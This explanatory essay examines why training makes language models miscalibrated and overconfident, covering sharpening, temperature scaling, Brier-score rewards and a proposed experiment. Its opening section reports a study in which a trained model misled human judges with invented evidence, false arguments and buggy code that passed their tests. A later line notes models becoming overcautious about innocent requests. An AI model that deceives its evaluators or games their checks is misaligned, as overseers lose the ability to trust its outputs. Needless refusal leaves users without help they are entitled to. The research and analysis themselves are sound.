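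The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Most people can't read the whole passage in three minutes, so the judges relied heavily on the model's argument.

| | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
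|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers the judges approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers the judges approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | up 18.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. Wen and colleagues calculated the last row only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

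Confident wording was at most part of the cause. After training, the model gave selective or invented evidence for wrong answers, along with consistent but false arguments. Its programs became harder to read and passed the judges' tests while still containing errors. The experiment didn't separate the effect of tone from the effects of these other changes, and it didn't measure the models' calibration.

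The judges also became more confident in their mistaken approvals, but this is weaker evidence because their pay encouraged them to sound sure. When judging programs, they earned $9 for a correct judgment made with 100% confidence, $1 for an incorrect one, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A judge who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong could expect $5 from claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a proper scoring rule and that they deliberately discouraged judges from answering 50%.

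In the earlier illustration, the rater's catch rate stayed fixed, but training can evidently lower it. With the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that judges did not approve fell from 59% to 35%. If b = 0.2 and L = 1, that drop alone would lower the threshold for confident wording from a 66% chance of being right to 43%.

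## Whether rewarded confidence explains the calibration loss

Training can damage a language model's calibration even if nobody rewards it for sounding confident. Any reward that scores one answer above another makes the higher-scoring answer more probable, and enough training can raise that probability far above the answer's chance of being right. Models also become overconfident when a computer program, rather than a rater, checks their answers. A loss of calibration after preference training is therefore weak evidence by itself that raters reward confidence.

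### The first measurements

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and compared the probability the model gave each option with how often that option was right. Calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training (all training after the base model, including preference training).

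The calculation included all four options, so it probably understates GPT-4's overconfidence in its top answers. Suppose a model assigns 95% to its top answer and divides the other 5% equally among the remaining three, but the top answer is right only 75% of the time. The gap between assigned probability and accuracy is 0.20 for the top answer and about 0.07 for each of the others, which averages to 0.10 over all four.

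OpenAI published no figures for the intermediate training stages, so the comparison can't show how much of the calibration loss came from preference training. Confident wording is still unlikely to be a direct cause, because an answer that is just the letter B contains no hedging or confident phrasing for a rater to like or dislike.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had already suggested a different cause. Their largest base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but preference-trained versions looked badly miscalibrated. This didn't surprise them, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, tends to concentrate the model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

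They found that one adjustment, called temperature, repaired most of the damage. It changes the probability pᵢ of each option to

adjusted pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With T = 2.5, the value that worked on three different tests, a 99% probability for one of two options becomes 86%, and a 90% probability becomes 71%. The adjustment adds no information about the question, so it could work only because the preference-trained models still tended to give lower probabilities to answers more likely to be wrong. Training had exaggerated the differences between the probabilities in a fairly regular way.

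Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature couldn't repair. Later work partly supports the warning. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that the size of the shift varies, and predicted a separate temperature for each token. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three tests.

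Changing the temperature can't separate answers that all have a probability of exactly 1. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini returned that probability on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Replacing every 1 with some other number still wouldn't show a user which of those answers are doubtful.

### The numbers that models state

Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than its answer probability on science and trivia questions. The table gives their results for four other preference-trained models of the time. The first number in each cell is the calibration error of answer probability, and the second is that of stated confidence.

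| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Both measures did badly on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The prompt also mattered a lot. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for four guesses with a probability for each, the error of its stated confidence fell to 0.065 on SciQ and 0.203 on TruthfulQA.

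Tian and colleagues didn't compare stated confidence before and after preference training, so they can't show that it stayed as well calibrated. But their results show that a model whose answer probabilities are poorly calibrated may still be able to state its confidence more accurately.

Recent models vary widely in calibration. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models in July 2026. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had written short answers about happiness, and the models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

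| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 was overconfident by 65. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost equalled its accuracy. But for five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher for wrong answers, so a model's average confidence can match its accuracy even if its confidence in individual answers is useless.

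The test used only three texts, which Lee chose because their style misleads readers about the writer's age, so the figures are weak evidence about calibration in general. They suggest that modern training doesn't push every model's stated confidence in the same direction. Lee had no access to versions of the models from before post-training and couldn't tell what caused the differences.

### Sharpening when raters don't care about tone

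Sharpening means that training concentrates probability on the best-scoring answer. This happens whenever answers differ in score, and the difference can come from anything the raters notice, including how plausible an answer seems.

Suppose there are many questions, each with two plausible answers. For each question, the starting model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the other 40%. The more probable answer is right 60% of the time, so the model is calibrated. Both answers are plainly worded, and the raters have no preference about tone. The raters don't look anything up, but their guesses lean the same way as the model's probabilities, and they pick the more probable answer 60% of the time.

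As in the Luganville example, a 60% preference gives the favourite a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in the reward model's score. After training, the odds of the favourite are

(0.6/0.4) · exp(0.41/β) = 1.5^(1 + 1/β).

The favourite's probability rises from 60% to 69% with β = 1, and to 99% with β = 0.1. The favourites are still right 60% of the time, so with β = 0.1 the calibration error rises from zero to 0.39, although neither the model nor the raters have become more certain of the facts.

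A temperature of 1 + 1/β, or 11 in the second case, would undo this exactly. It would also work for questions on which both the model and the raters favour one answer 90% of the time, because the raters' preferences then exaggerate the model's confidence in the same way on every question. If the raters chose the favourite only 60% of the time on those questions too, the same temperature would turn the model's original 90% into 64%. One temperature is therefore enough only when differences in score are proportional to the model's own confidence, measured in log-odds. Kadavath and colleagues' repair fits this pattern, unlike the shifts that vary from token to token.

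Sharpening can affect the phrasing as well as the answer. Suppose a model gives Port Vila a 60% chance in total, split equally between three ways of writing it. If training makes the model always use the same phrase, the probability of that exact text rises from 20% to 60%, even though the model answers Port Vila just as often as before. Researchers can avoid this problem by using lettered options or by adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning.

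*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) takes the second approach, comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised training on example answers, and one with direct preference optimisation after the supervised training. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the third was significantly miscalibrated. This points to preference training more clearly than the GPT-4 figures do, because the supervised stage appears to have done little harm to calibration.

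Supervised training helps protect calibration because it scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next, which is a proper scoring rule. If Port Vila is the right continuation in 60% of similar cases, the model scores best by giving it a probability of 60%. Preference training replaces that rule with one that only compares answers.

But the Mistral comparison doesn't show which feature of the preferences caused the calibration loss. Adding up answers by meaning keeps most differences in tone out of the measurement, though raters' dislike of hedges may have affected what the model learned less directly. The comparison would have come out the same if raters had ignored tone completely and the loss had come from sharpening.

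### A reward for being right

Many developers now also train models with a right-or-wrong reward, especially for mathematics and programming. A program checks the final answer and gives one point if it is correct and none if it isn't. The model usually writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above their average more likely.

This reward neither favors nor penalizes confident wording. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p, whether the model states 50% confidence or 100% and whether it hedges or not.

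For answer probability, however, the reward does favour certainty. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and the alternative 40% of the time, and these match each answer's chance of being correct. The model will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gives the likelier answer, it will be right 60% of the time. The average score is therefore highest when the model puts all its probability on the likelier answer, but that probability then no longer measures how likely the model is to be right.

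*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct observation of the increase in confidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition for school students. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts calibration error only in groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

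They also offer a proof that the best solution under this reward puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is slightly too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. The best solution only has to give wrong responses no probability. Near-certainty is justified on problems the model has learned to solve. The danger, as Ma and colleagues also argue, is that it carries over to similar problems that the model gets wrong.

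In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) report a different kind of damage. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with a right-or-wrong reward and measured confidence by the average log probability of the words in an answer. As the models became more accurate, this measure became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

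They trace the decline to a training step that increases the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Suppose that in each of three pairs, confidence in the right answer is 0.1 higher than in the wrong one. If training changes these differences to 2.0, −0.1 and −0.1, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.6, but the right answer now has higher confidence in only one pair. Training can therefore greatly widen the difference in an easy case while making harder cases worse.

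### Whether training does harm or only fails to help

Not every study finds that a right-or-wrong reward worsens calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models trained on common-sense questions and on judging whether requests were safe, using the probability of the final answer token as the measure of confidence. Calibration error fell in all 12 combinations of model and test set, for example from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points for the largest model on CommonsenseQA.

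But the models were already extremely overconfident when this training began. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, the published figures imply an average confidence between 97% and 99% before training, which left almost no room for an increase, and between 98% and 100% afterwards. The calibration error fell because accuracy rose, as Yaldiz and colleagues point out.

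The final token is also a poor measure of doubt in a model that reasons before answering. Suppose the model's reasoning arrives at B in six attempts out of ten and at A in the other four, and each time it gives the final letter a probability of 99%. The ten attempts together suggest 60% confidence in B, but each attempt shows 99% confidence in its own answer because the model is only copying out a conclusion it has already reached. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to this copying. They conclude that reinforcement learning couldn't favour attempts with calibrated final tokens because the starting model didn't produce any.

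Supervised training on the same tasks did much better, with errors between 3.5 and 12 points. The comparison isn't entirely fair to reinforcement learning, because the supervised models learned to answer without reasoning and so had no conclusion to copy.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, add direct preference optimisation to the comparison. They further trained a Qwen3-4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning in three ways, each on the same data from seven sets of tasks. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they measured confidence by the probability the model gave its answer. For the rest, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

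| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper's abstract says that reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, but in these results both lowered the calibration error. Only direct preference optimisation reduced the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and only slightly. Xie, Liu and Yao attribute the lower errors to the gains in accuracy, as Yaldiz and colleagues do. Supervised training also had an advantage, because its data included the question of whether an answer was correct, so the model practised the judgment that the researchers tested.

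Whether a study finds harm thus depends partly on the model's initial confidence and on which measure the researchers use. A model that starts at 98% average confidence has little room to become more overconfident, unlike one that starts at 88%. A gain in accuracy lowers an overconfident model's calibration error even if its confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In all the studies, models trained with a right-or-wrong reward ended up overconfident without a rater being involved.

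Confidence scores clustered near 0 and 1 can cause practical problems even when average calibration improves. Xie, Liu and Yao built a system that looks up documents when the model's confidence falls below a chosen threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had a confidence between those values. After supervised training, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the system searched.

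### Tests that reward guessing

Tests can encourage the same behaviour as a right-or-wrong reward. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses.

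Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold t with each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores zero. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point. At 75% it costs three points, and at 90% it costs nine. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer in the first case and decline in the other two.

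Ordinary scoring corresponds to a threshold of zero, which puts the model in the same position as Backus and Little's experts, who guess on questions they can't answer because the audience checks only whether the answer is right. This can happen even if the audience doesn't prefer confidence. The proposed penalty gives a model an incentive to admit ignorance, but it rewards only the decision whether to answer. At a threshold of 75%, a model with a 76% chance of being right and one with a 99% chance will both answer, and neither will score higher for saying how sure it is.

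### Paying for honest confidence

A right-or-wrong reward can be turned into one that encourages honest confidence by adding a Brier score. The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a stated confidence c between 0 and 1, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. As Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give it in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the reward is

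reward = z − (c − z)².

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

The model's expected reward is highest when it picks the answer most likely to be right and states that probability as its confidence (c = p). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. Picking an answer with a 40% chance and stating 40% confidence earns only 0.16, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer.

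Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. If correct answers also earn a point, that strategy earns zero, which is less than an honest attempt with any chance of success would earn on average.

*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT's EECS department, where several of RLCR's developers work, reports that RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90% with no loss of accuracy. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model, partly on question sets it hadn't trained on. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward worsened the same model's calibration.

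This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce overconfident statements, because the training method was much the same in both cases and the difference came from the reward. It doesn't show that rewarding confidence causes the usual problem. The ordinary reward had no bonus for confidence, and a model can become overconfident when nothing in the reward discourages it.

Ma and colleagues later found that RLCR led to lower accuracy on the AIME than ordinary training, and they explain why accuracy and calibration can conflict. If an overconfident model's right answers tend to come with higher confidence, a training step that makes right answers more likely also raises its average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. Their method therefore rewards the solution text only for correctness and the confidence number only for calibration. Across five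 sets of mathematics problems, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the starting model.

Wang, Luo and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced calibration error but made the model no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its stated confidence mostly moved between a few high numbers. On a harder set of problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

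The cause they propose is that a model can learn only from the numbers it tries. In the three models they examined before this training, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 0.5. For each possible number, the pressure to use it more often is proportional to

(how often the model states it) · (its expected reward − the average reward).

When an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model gets a better expected Brier score by stating 30% confidence (−0.21) than by stating 90% (−0.57). But if it states 90% in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 30% in the remaining case, the pressure towards 30% is only about 0.00036. If it stated both numbers equally often, the pressure would be 0.09, or 250 times as strong.

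They therefore add a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning, to make the model use the whole confidence scale. The model first attempts each question 50 times. The target confidence for an attempt is halfway between the overall success rate and the result of that attempt, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30% of the attempts succeed, right ones get a target of 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15, so the average over all attempts is 0.30. This supervised training improved calibration and discrimination for five methods of rewarding confidence, over 16 test sets.

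These later results suggest that the reward is necessary but not sufficient for well-calibrated statements. If the model already tends to report 90% confidence when training starts, that tendency will be hard to change even with a proper scoring rule.

### How much raters explain for each kind of confidence

A preference for confident tone probably explains little of the calibration loss in answer probabilities. The loss appears on lettered options, which have no tone, and in measurements that group answers by meaning. Sharpening is enough to produce it, and a reward for correctness produces similarly extreme probabilities without raters. Raters still matter because their judgments supply the score differences that preference training magnifies, but those differences could come entirely from what the answers claim rather than from their tone.

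The evidence on stated confidence is more mixed. Leng and colleagues changed the confidence their models stated by correcting the rewards, so the reward can have an effect. But both models were already badly calibrated before preference training, and ordinary preference training didn't make either worse on average. Most of the overconfidence they measured must therefore have come from earlier stages of training. The models may have learned it from human writing, where people who bother to state a number often state a high one.

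When training prompts don't ask for a confidence number, the main problem may be that nothing teaches the model to give low ones. This would have the same result as the reward models' bias, and which of the two matters more probably differs between developers.

Raters and reward models are more likely to be responsible for the change in wording than for any other part of the calibration loss. If a hedged and a plain answer get the same score, the preference-training objective leaves their relative frequency unchanged, so sharpening alone can't remove hedges. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored the two kinds of answer very differently, and the raters in Zhou and colleagues' data scored them slightly differently.

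Temperature also has little effect on wording. Zhou and colleagues generated answers at the maximum temperature and found that models still used strengtheners more often than hedges. Raising the temperature largely corrected the calibration of answer probabilities in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that miscalibrated probabilities and overconfident wording have at least partly different causes.

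Even so, the evidence about wording is indirect. A model could learn to avoid hedges from supervised examples of good answers, which are often written plainly, before any rater compares two answers. Preference training also doesn't always reduce hedging. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, its models could become too cautious about innocent requests and hedge excessively after preference training. Whether a model ends up hedging more or less may depend on the raters' instructions and the kind of question.

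### An experiment that would separate the causes

Building on the work with the three Mistral models, researchers could take one model after supervised training and train several copies of it, changing only the reward. They would measure answer probability, stated confidence and wording before and after this training, using the same prompts and grouping answers by meaning. The table gives the predictions for answer probability if a single cause produced the whole calibration loss.

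| Reward | If raters' taste for confident tone is the cause | If sharpening is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Calibration gets worse | Calibration gets worse |
| Same reward model with the effect of hedges and strengtheners removed | Little change | Calibration gets worse |
| Same reward model, altered to favour hedges | Confidence falls | Calibration gets worse |
| Right or wrong | Little change | Calibration gets worse |

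The third row is the most useful. If a model trained to hedge still assigns 99% to answers that are right 60% of the time, a preference for confident tone can't have made its answer probabilities extreme. Its wording should become more cautious, so the experiment would also show how much the confidence it expresses can differ from the probabilities it assigns.

Suppose calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12 with the ordinary reward model and to 0.10 with the tone-neutral one. Rewarded tone would then account for a fifth of the increase. Researchers would have to compare models that had moved equally far from the starting model, because removing the effect of tone also makes the reward scores less varied and might weaken the training.

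Training another copy only on the answers that raters chose, without comparing them to rejected ones, would show how much a model learns by imitating plain prose. To test stated confidence, half of the training prompts for every version should include a request for a numerical confidence, and one version should be trained with that number scored by the Brier rule. Raters would also need to compare answers that differ only in a hedge, with and without access to the right answer, to connect the result to people as well as to reward models.
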